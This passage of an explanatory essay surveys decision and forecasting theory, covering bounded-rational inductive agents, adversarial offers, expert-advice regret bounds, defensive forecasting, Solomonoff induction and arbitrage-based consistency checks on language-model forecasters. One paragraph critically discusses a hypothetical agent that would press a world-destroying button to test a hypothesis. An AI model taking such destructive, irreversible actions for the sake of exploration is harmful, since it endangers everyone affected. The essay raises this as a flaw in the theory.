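| 20 | about 10¹⁷ | 430 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³⁴ | about 250,000 |

The larger allowance totals about $102 over the first 1,000 rounds, so the guaranteed earnings in the digit example fall from $137 to $48. A designer has to decide how much to spend on testing unlikely hypotheses and which ones to test first. The criterion doesn't help with these decisions, just as it doesn't help with the order of LIA's traders.

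### Offers that depend on the agent's own choice

One reason to leave the rewards of untaken options undefined is that they can depend on which option the agent chooses. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes to a buyer, who may buy one or neither. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses a version in which each box costs $1 and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box she expects the buyer not to buy. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as already fixed. Since the predictor expected the buyer to take at most one box, the buyer must give at least one box a 50 per cent chance or better of holding the money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to the buyer, who therefore buys it. Because the predictor is reliable, the box is nearly always empty.

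The 2023 paper reduces this to the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. One option pays 50 cents for certain. The other pays a dollar if the agent's program, when run on this problem, chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact, including its own choice, could not choose the better option, because the other option would be worth a dollar if it took the 50 cents and nothing if it didn't.

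A BRIA avoids this difficulty because it never has to determine what the other option would have paid. One hypothesis recommends taking the 50 cents and promises a reward of 50 cents. Following it always yields that reward, so the agent must average at least 50 cents in the limit. The other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the proportion of rounds in which the agent takes the 50 cents tends to 100 per cent.

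Learning theorists often judge an agent by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best strategy in a comparison class. On the Simplified Adversarial Offer, any deterministic agent falls 50 cents short of the other option in every round. An agent that can randomize in a way the environment can't predict can drive its average regret to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues are uneasy about a standard of rationality that depends on having a source of such randomness.

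Oesterheld and colleagues also argue that low regret can be the wrong aim. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent chooses option A. Option A pays 25 cents plus 50p cents, and option B pays 25p cents more than A. An agent that always chooses A gets 75 cents per round and has a regret of 25 cents, while an agent that always chooses B has no regret but gets only 25 cents. A causal decision theorist might still defend B, as they acknowledge, but it's hard to recommend a learning rule to a person with limited time if it earns her 50 cents less per round. The objection matters only where payoffs depend on predictions of the agent, which they don't in most of a mathematician's decisions.

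The theorem on guaranteed rewards implies that a BRIA also learns to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory recommends, if the predictor foresees the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. If the predictor knows only that the agent usually takes both boxes, the large prize will be missing on the rare occasions when the agent tests taking one. The hypothesis that recommends one box then earns little when tested, and the theorem doesn't apply.

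### Two such agents in a game

The paper's result about games is a *folk theorem*, a result showing that many different outcomes are possible when players interact. A player's *maximin* payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action, whatever the other player does. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, including a mixture of joint actions, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to it as desired. Conversely, every BRIA whose set of hypotheses includes the simplest fixed strategies averages at least its maximin payoff in the limit.

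In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with its 3 dollars each for cooperating and 1 dollar each for defecting, let a player who cooperates against a defector get nothing. (Dividing by five, the largest reward, puts the rewards in the required range.) A player who defects always gets at least a dollar, so the theorem allows mutual cooperation. The proof constructs the two agents roughly as follows:

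- Both agents always estimate 2 dollars.
- In about 98 per cent of rounds, which a shared random process selects, both cooperate and neither tests anything.
- In the remaining rounds, one agent picks an action and tests every hypothesis that recommends it and promises more than 2 dollars. The other agent defects.

A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 dollars is therefore tested only when the opponent also defects. Each test earns 1 dollar, so the hypothesis's record falls by 3 dollars. The agents average nearly 3 dollars, so they don't overestimate, and they have enough grounds under the criterion to reject every hypothesis that promises more than 2 dollars.

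Oesterheld and colleagues find this result compelling because two common learning methods, fictitious play and regret minimization, necessarily end in mutual defection. But the proof relies on biased tests, which coincide with the opponent's defections. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises $2.50 therefore fails every test, even though it would be right in 98 per cent of rounds. Similar constructions can leave each player averaging barely more than a dollar. The theorem shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but not that two agents built separately will do so. According to the paper's conclusion, the theory can justify playing a Nash equilibrium, but none of the paper's theorems proves this, and the conclusion leaves open whether play converges to Nash equilibria with randomized strategies.

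*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) approaches cooperation differently. Its agents are Bayesian and predict their own actions and observations, so each can learn about others that run similar algorithms. The paper reports forms of cooperation that agents can't achieve if they treat themselves as separate from their environment. Its most general agents start from Solomonoff's uncomputable prior, so they are only an ideal for comparison.

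### Early rounds, rare decisions and ruinous tests

Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory won't tell anyone how best to use ten hours on a particular computer, or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). They add that a theory that could do this "cannot exist". They don't prove this claim, which is most convincing for a theory meant to cover every possible problem. They contrast their approach with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work on bounded optimality, the search for the best program that a given machine can run. Such programs are hard to design. General BRIAs are easier to construct, but they behave reasonably only in the limit.

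The criterion constrains early rounds as little as logical induction does. If later problems don't depend on earlier choices, an agent could buy the ticket instead of taking the 15 cents in each of the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds and still meet the criterion.

The criterion is weaker than logical induction in one respect. For any pattern and margin of error, the errors in a logical inductor's prices eventually stay within that margin. A BRIA may go on choosing badly forever if it does so rarely enough. It could estimate 15 cents but buy the ticket in rounds 1, 10, 100 and every later power of ten, because those rounds have no effect on its long-run average reward. This would be a serious fault in an agent whose important decisions are rare, such as a mathematician who chooses a research topic once every few years but makes routine decisions every day.

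The theory also assumes that the agent learns its reward before the next round. Logical induction was meant for questions whose answers may take a very long time to arrive, but the auction as published can't handle a reward that comes a thousand rounds late.

Tests can be dangerous, too. A failed test costs the agent at most a dollar in the current round, and the criterion ignores any effect on later rounds. Suppose a hypothesis recommends pressing Demski's button that destroys the world, and promises a dollar for it. An agent that uses the auction will press the button as soon as that hypothesis has accumulated enough money to outbid the others. Oesterheld and colleagues state that their agents consider only the present reward, but they don't discuss tests that the agent might not survive.

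Auctions can be designed to take later rewards into account. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, place the BRIA in a line of learning systems that includes John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine". In the simpler of their two designs, the winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner, collects any immediate reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. A sub-agent can therefore profit from an action that earns no immediate reward if it leads to a situation that others will pay for. At equilibrium, bids should match the long-run value of each situation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite a proof that in a related market, a Nash equilibrium among the sub-agents produces the best overall policy. The proof doesn't limit how many rounds the market takes to reach that equilibrium.

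Researchers who have tried to extend BRIAs to longer plans have found another difficulty. Suppose an action leads to a situation worth either 9 dollars or 1 dollar, depending on a coin toss, so the action is worth 5 dollars before the toss. A rival that sees the coin can bid just over 5 dollars after a good toss and nothing after a bad one. The sub-agent that took the action then receives about 5 dollars or 1 dollar, an average of 3, so it won't bid more than 3 dollars for an action worth 5. Competition among several equally well-informed rivals would push the price after a good toss towards 9 dollars, but an agent may not yet have such rivals early in its learning.

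## Theories and tests that give guarantees in finite time

A logical inductor and a BRIA can both behave absurdly for 10¹⁰⁰ rounds and still satisfy their criteria. Some theories of prediction from statistics and machine learning limit how badly a forecaster can do by a given round. But their guarantees cover only a chosen set of rivals or tests, and the forecaster usually has to learn each answer before the next question.

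### Keeping up with the best of a thousand experts

In *prediction with expert advice*, a learner answers T questions one at a time. For each question, it receives forecasts from N experts, makes its own, then learns the answer and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as its squared error. The experts can be people, programs or formulas, and the answers can follow any pattern or none. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the best expert's total loss.

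The standard method gives the experts equal weights at the start and forecasts the weighted average of their advice. After each answer, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η · loss), where η is a small positive number. If the best expert's total loss is L, its weight at the end is e^(−ηL), so the total weight of all the experts is at least that large. But the total weight shrinks whenever the learner does badly, because the learner's forecast is an average and can be bad only if heavily weighted experts were wrong too. Together these facts limit the regret to

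(ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η turns this into

√((T/2) · ln N).

With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 experts, the bound is about 186 units of loss, or less than 0.02 per round. It holds for every sequence of answers, as long as the loss from the average of several forecasts never exceeds the average of their losses, as with squared error.

For squared error, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives a method with an even better bound. With N experts, its regret never exceeds (ln N)/2, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 experts that is about 3.5. If one expert always gives the right answer with certainty, the learner can be wrong by half or more at most 13 times, since each such error adds at least 0.25 to its regret. With a million experts, the limit would be 27 times.

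A mathematician with a thousand rules of thumb for judging conjectures could therefore calculate in advance how far she might fall behind the best rule over her next 10,000 conjectures. She couldn't calculate this from the logical induction criterion. But the bound doesn't show whether any of the rules is good, and one of the 13 errors could be about the conjecture she cares about most.

These results assume a finite set of experts fixed in advance, bounded losses, and an answer to each question before the next one. Mathematics violates the last assumption. Losses stay bounded even for unproved statements, because the squared error of a probability never exceeds 1. The bound can also cover an infinite list of experts if the learner gives them unequal starting weights. Its regret against an expert with weight w is then at most half of ln(1/w). For a 1,000-bit program with weight 2^−1000, that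 is about 347 units, although a learner that consulted every program of that length could never finish a round.

### When the answers come late

A learner can tolerate a fixed delay in receiving answers. If every answer takes 30 rounds to arrive, the learner can run 30 copies of the standard method and give each copy every thirtieth question, so that each copy receives its last answer before its next question. The total regret is √30 times as large as without the delay, or about 1,020 units over 10,000 rounds (0.1 a round).

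Delays that keep growing can destroy the guarantee. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show this with a series of fair coins. The learner forecasts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and sees how each coin landed only after making all its forecasts for that coin. The best forecast is always 50 per cent, which gives a loss of a quarter of a unit each time.

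After four coins, a learner that always forecasts 50 per cent has made 1,111 forecasts and lost about 278 units. Suppose one expert always says heads and the fourth coin lands heads. That expert has lost at most 111 units, because only 111 of the forecasts were about the first three coins. The learner's regret is therefore at least 166 units, even though its forecasts were sensible. If the experts are "always heads", "always tails" and "always 50 per cent", the formula for prompt answers would have capped regret at only 25 units.

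Even a cleverer learner can't avoid this problem. To avoid a large regret against either "always heads" or "always tails", it would have to favor the correct side of every new coin, and with fair coins it will fail to do so infinitely often. Its average regret therefore can't tend to zero. This happens because a single lucky guess about the fourth coin, for example, counts as a thousand successes. The same problem can arise without any randomness, such as when a learner forecasts many parts of a large physics simulation that all depend on one chaotic event.

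Giving later forecasts less weight, so that each coin counts equally, works for these coins but fails for a series with much longer blocks. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor regard tailoring the weights to each new series as little better than building in the right expert from the start.

Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm, EvOp, compares two experts only on forecasts spaced far enough apart that the answer to each arrives before the next forecast. The patient buyer, the trader in the proof of provability induction, also waits in this way. If some expert gives the best possible forecasts for a family of questions, EvOp's forecasts eventually approach that expert's. But they call their bounds on the waiting time "very, very weak". In the digit program, a comparison that starts with run 1 has only four results until day 2^65536. EvOp also has no guarantee for a family of questions if every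 expert is slightly wrong about it.

### Setting prices against a known bettor

Defensive forecasting gives finite-time guarantees with a device very similar to LIA's market. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game in which a forecaster sets a price each round for a ticket that pays a dollar if some event happens. Before the forecaster moves, a bettor called Skeptic announces how many tickets it would buy or sell at every possible price. This number has to vary continuously with the price. The forecaster then chooses as follows:

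- If Skeptic would make no trade at some price, the forecaster sets that price.
- If Skeptic would buy at every price, the forecaster sets the price at a dollar.
- If Skeptic would sell at every price, the forecaster sets the price at zero.

One of these cases always applies because Skeptic's order is continuous. Skeptic can't gain in any of them, whatever happens, so its capital never grows. To get forecasts with a desired property, a designer invents a Skeptic that would get rich if the forecasts lacked that property, and then sets prices against it.

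| | Defensive forecasting | LIA |
|---|---|---|
| The bettor | A mixture of strategies that the designer chose | A mixture of budgeted copies of all efficient traders, who join one a day |
| Finding prices | Repeatedly halve the range of one price | Search through lists of prices for many sentences at once |
| The bettor's gain | Nothing in any round | At most 2^−n dollars on day n |
| Learning the outcome | Before the next round | When the deductive process settles the sentence, if it ever does |
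| What follows | Calculable limits on the forecaster's errors | No efficient trader wins without limit |

The forecaster can still stop Skeptic's capital from growing when pricing many sentences together, so joint pricing does not explain why the guarantees differ. *Predictions as statements and decisions* includes a lemma of Takemura's that extends the result to a much wider range of outcomes, including truth assignments to a whole list of sentences, though finding suitable prices is harder. The idea is older than logical induction. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with essentially introducing the continuous version, which others later rediscovered.

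The continuity condition serves the same purpose in both theories. In an example by the statistician Philip Dawid, an event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 50 per cent. This corresponds to the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". The forecaster's prices approach 50 per cent, but events priced just below that always happen and events priced at or above it never do. Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who reads the prices with only finite precision could detect this fault.

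To get calibrated forecasts, suppose that Skeptic starts with a dollar and divides it equally among 40 accounts, two for each of 20 price bands. When the price falls in a band, one of its accounts buys a fiftieth of a ticket for every dollar it holds, and the other sells as many. (Both taper their orders at the edges of the band.) If events in the band happened more often than the prices implied, the buying account would grow exponentially. But Skeptic's total never exceeds a dollar, so no account can grow more than fortyfold. The inequality that Vovk and colleagues derive then limits the average error over n forecasts in the band to

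(ln 40)/(0.02 · n) + 0.02.

After 1,000 forecasts in one band, the average forecast can differ from the actual frequency of the events by at most about 20 percentage points. After 10,000, the limit is less than 4 points, so if those forecasts averaged 80 per cent, the events have happened between 76 and 84 per cent of the time. The general calibration theorem for logical inductors guarantees only that the average bias comes close to zero infinitely often.

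Perdomo and Recht present a version that covers all smooth tests at once. For any weighting of forecasts between 0 and 1 in which the weight changes no faster than the forecast, the weighted errors over T rounds add up to at most √(2T), or about 141 for 10,000 forecasts. One algorithm can also combine calibration with low regret. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, shows that defensive forecasting keeps its regret guarantee even if the experts adjust their advice continuously in response to the learner's forecast, much as traders adjust their orders in response to prices.

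The method also takes little computation. Vovk and colleagues tried a simplified form on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, setting each forecast by halving the range of prices ten times. The forecasts fell soon after the zeros began and started to rise again with the ones, though they paused around 50 per cent.

Defensive forecasting guarantees only that its forecasts pass the tests the designer chose. Perdomo and Recht show that if the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the method repeats the previous outcome every time. After T forecasts, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. But if the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, every forecast after the first is completely wrong. LIA avoids depending on a short list of tests by eventually including every efficient trader, but it adds most of them far too late to help an agent with a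 deadline.

Prompt answers matter for these guarantees too. In the digit program, a forecaster on day 1,000 knows the results of only nine runs. It can't tell how much money Skeptic would have after the other 991, and the calibration inequality doesn't apply to those runs.

### Patterns that settle only some of the answers

Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable ideal that Garrabrant and colleagues compared with their algorithm, also has a finite bound. It predicts a sequence of bits by combining all programs that might generate the sequence, giving a program of k bits a weight of about 2^−k.

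Suppose that a k-bit program does generate the whole sequence. Multiply together the probabilities that the method gave to the bits that actually came up. The product can never fall below roughly 2^−k, because that one program contributes that much by itself. Every low probability for a correct bit makes the product smaller, so there can't be many of them. If the error on each bit is the probability that the method gave to the wrong value, the errors over the entire infinite sequence add up to at most

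k · ln 2 + a constant.

For a 1,000-bit program, this is about 693 plus the constant.

The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic as a whole, because no program can generate the truth values of all arithmetical sentences. A reasoner can hope to find only partial patterns. For example, every run of the digit program outputs a digit, but which digit may remain unpredictable. Likewise, a trader in a logical inductor's market bets only on the sentences it has a rule for, and the diagonal theorems concern one such family of sentences at a time. Finding patterns that fix only some of the bits is therefore closer to logical induction's task than learning a sequence that one program generates completely.

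A standard example is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that Solomonoff induction's errors on the repeated bits tend to zero, provided that it rescales its probabilities for the two possible values to add up to 1. They didn't show how fast the errors shrink, but *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives some rates.

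| What a k-bit program determines | Quantity with a finite bound | Size of the bound, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of the sequence | Total error | k |
| Some of the bits | Total squared error | k⁴ · 4ᵏ |
| The label of every example, within a time limit | Total squared error | k³ · (log k)⁴ |

The bound for partial patterns is exponential in the length of the program. It is about 10¹⁷ for a 20-bit pattern and 10⁶¹⁴ for a 1,000-bit one, before the unspecified constant. It also limits the sum of squared errors, in which small errors count for very little. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the unsquared errors add up to infinity, although their sum may grow slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of bits. They don't know whether a polynomial bound on the squared errors is possible, so the exponential bound may reflect a weakness of the proof.

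The last row of the table is much more encouraging, at around 10¹³ for a 1,000-bit program. It covers *online classification*, in which a learner sees an example, predicts its label and then learns the correct label. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with the task of telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is simple even though predicting the contents of the films would be extremely hard.

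The proof of the smaller bound doesn't cover judging conjectures, although the problem looks similar, with the conjecture as the example and its truth value as the label. The proof requires all the candidate rules to make predictions at the same points, and mathematical heuristics don't. For example, a heuristic about prime numbers makes no prediction about a claim in geometry. A collection of such heuristics is closer to the case in the middle row.

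Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains a far smaller bound for partial patterns by letting a hypothesis copy the predictor's own forecast wherever it has nothing to add. This is circular, since the predictor is itself built from the hypotheses. Kusum resolves the circle with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and that may answer at random where any fixed answer would cause a contradiction. The expected total of the squared errors is then at most

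(k + a constant) · (ln 2)/2,

where k is the length of the pattern's description. For 1,000 bits this is about 347 plus a term for the constant. The expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 10 percentage points is about 35,000 at most, again ignoring the constant.

Copying the predictor's forecast has the same effect as not trading. A trader with no opinion about a sentence leaves its price alone and loses nothing. This helps explain why, when weights are based on program length and answers arrive promptly, LIA's mistake bound also grows only in proportion to the length of a trader's program. Kusum's predictor is no more practical than LIA, because no program can compute a reflective oracle, though a program can approach one in the limit. Kusum also proves a calibration theorem with full convergence, whereas the general theorem for logical inductors has only "infinitely often".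 Kusum notes that in this setting each answer arrives before the next forecast.

### Measuring arbitrage on a given day

Someone who must act before learning any answers can still check whether her probabilities are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned the idea behind the Dutch book argument into a score. They asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and calculated the largest profit an *arbitrageur* could guarantee by betting on the inconsistencies.

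The arbitrageur trades against a standard kind of automated market whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. Moving a claim's price from a to b earns ln(b/a) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it is false. Suppose the model gives 60 per cent each to a claim and its negation. The arbitrageur moves both prices to 50 cents, losing 18 cents on whichever is true and gaining 22 on the other, for a guaranteed profit of 4 cents. At 70 per cent each, the profit would be 17 cents.

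The score gives more weight to inconsistencies near certainty. Probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent for a claim and its negation add up to 110 per cent, 10 points too many, and yield a profit of 1 cent. Probabilities of 89 and 1 per cent are also off by 10 points, but yield nearly 6 cents. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 1 cent or more as a failure.

The tests covered ten logical relations. One requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability. Another, the conditional check, requires the probability of "P and Q" to equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. The questions came from two forecasting websites and from news articles, and their answers became known after the models' training data ended. Most models answered 5,000 groups of related questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check,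 which requires the probabilities of P and "not P" to add up to 1, on more than half the pairs.

Less consistent models also tended to be less accurate. The table shows the correlation between several measures and the models' average squared error, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Arbitrage profit, conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
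| Arbitrage profit, negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The overall arbitrage score did only slightly better than a knowledge test unrelated to forecasting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may simply be better at both tasks, and that they compared only a few forecasters. On the news questions, the negation check's correlation had the wrong sign. The conditional check is more promising, but with ten checks and few models, some high correlations could arise by chance.

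A better test of whether consistency leads to accuracy is to remove the arbitrage and measure accuracy again. Paleka and colleagues did this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that puts several related questions to a model and replaces its answers with the prices that the arbitrageur would set. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and repeated the correction up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the program used, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The correction doesn't guarantee consistency even on the chosen check. If a model gives 50, 60 and 70 per cent to three wordings of one question, averaging the neighbouring pairs produces 55 and 65, which still disagree.

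A forecaster that knows nothing and answers 50 per cent to every question still satisfies seven of the ten relations, including negation and rewording. It fails the conditional check because half of a half is a quarter, not a half, and it fails a longer version of that check for the same reason. Those two checks also had the highest average correlations with accuracy, so a low profit on them is probably better evidence of accuracy than a low profit on negation.

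For someone with a deadline, the arbitrage score has an advantage over the logical induction criterion because it applies to one day's probabilities and doesn't require knowing any answers. Paleka and colleagues have therefore built a set of 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. A mathematician who finds that she has given 70 per cent to both a conjecture and its negation knows that she should change at least one of those probabilities now. But a low score covers only the relations that somebody thought to check. Mercier and colleagues' result implies that, in arithmetic, every forecaster that a computer can run offers a guaranteed profit to someone who knows the right theorem.

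A low score is also weak evidence that a forecaster has learned from experience. A reasoner who gives 2 per cent to "run 1,000 outputs a digit" and 98 per cent to its negation offers no profit on the negation check, whatever the earlier runs output. The method of expert advice would count that forecast as a loss relative to any expert who expected a digit, but only after the run had output one.
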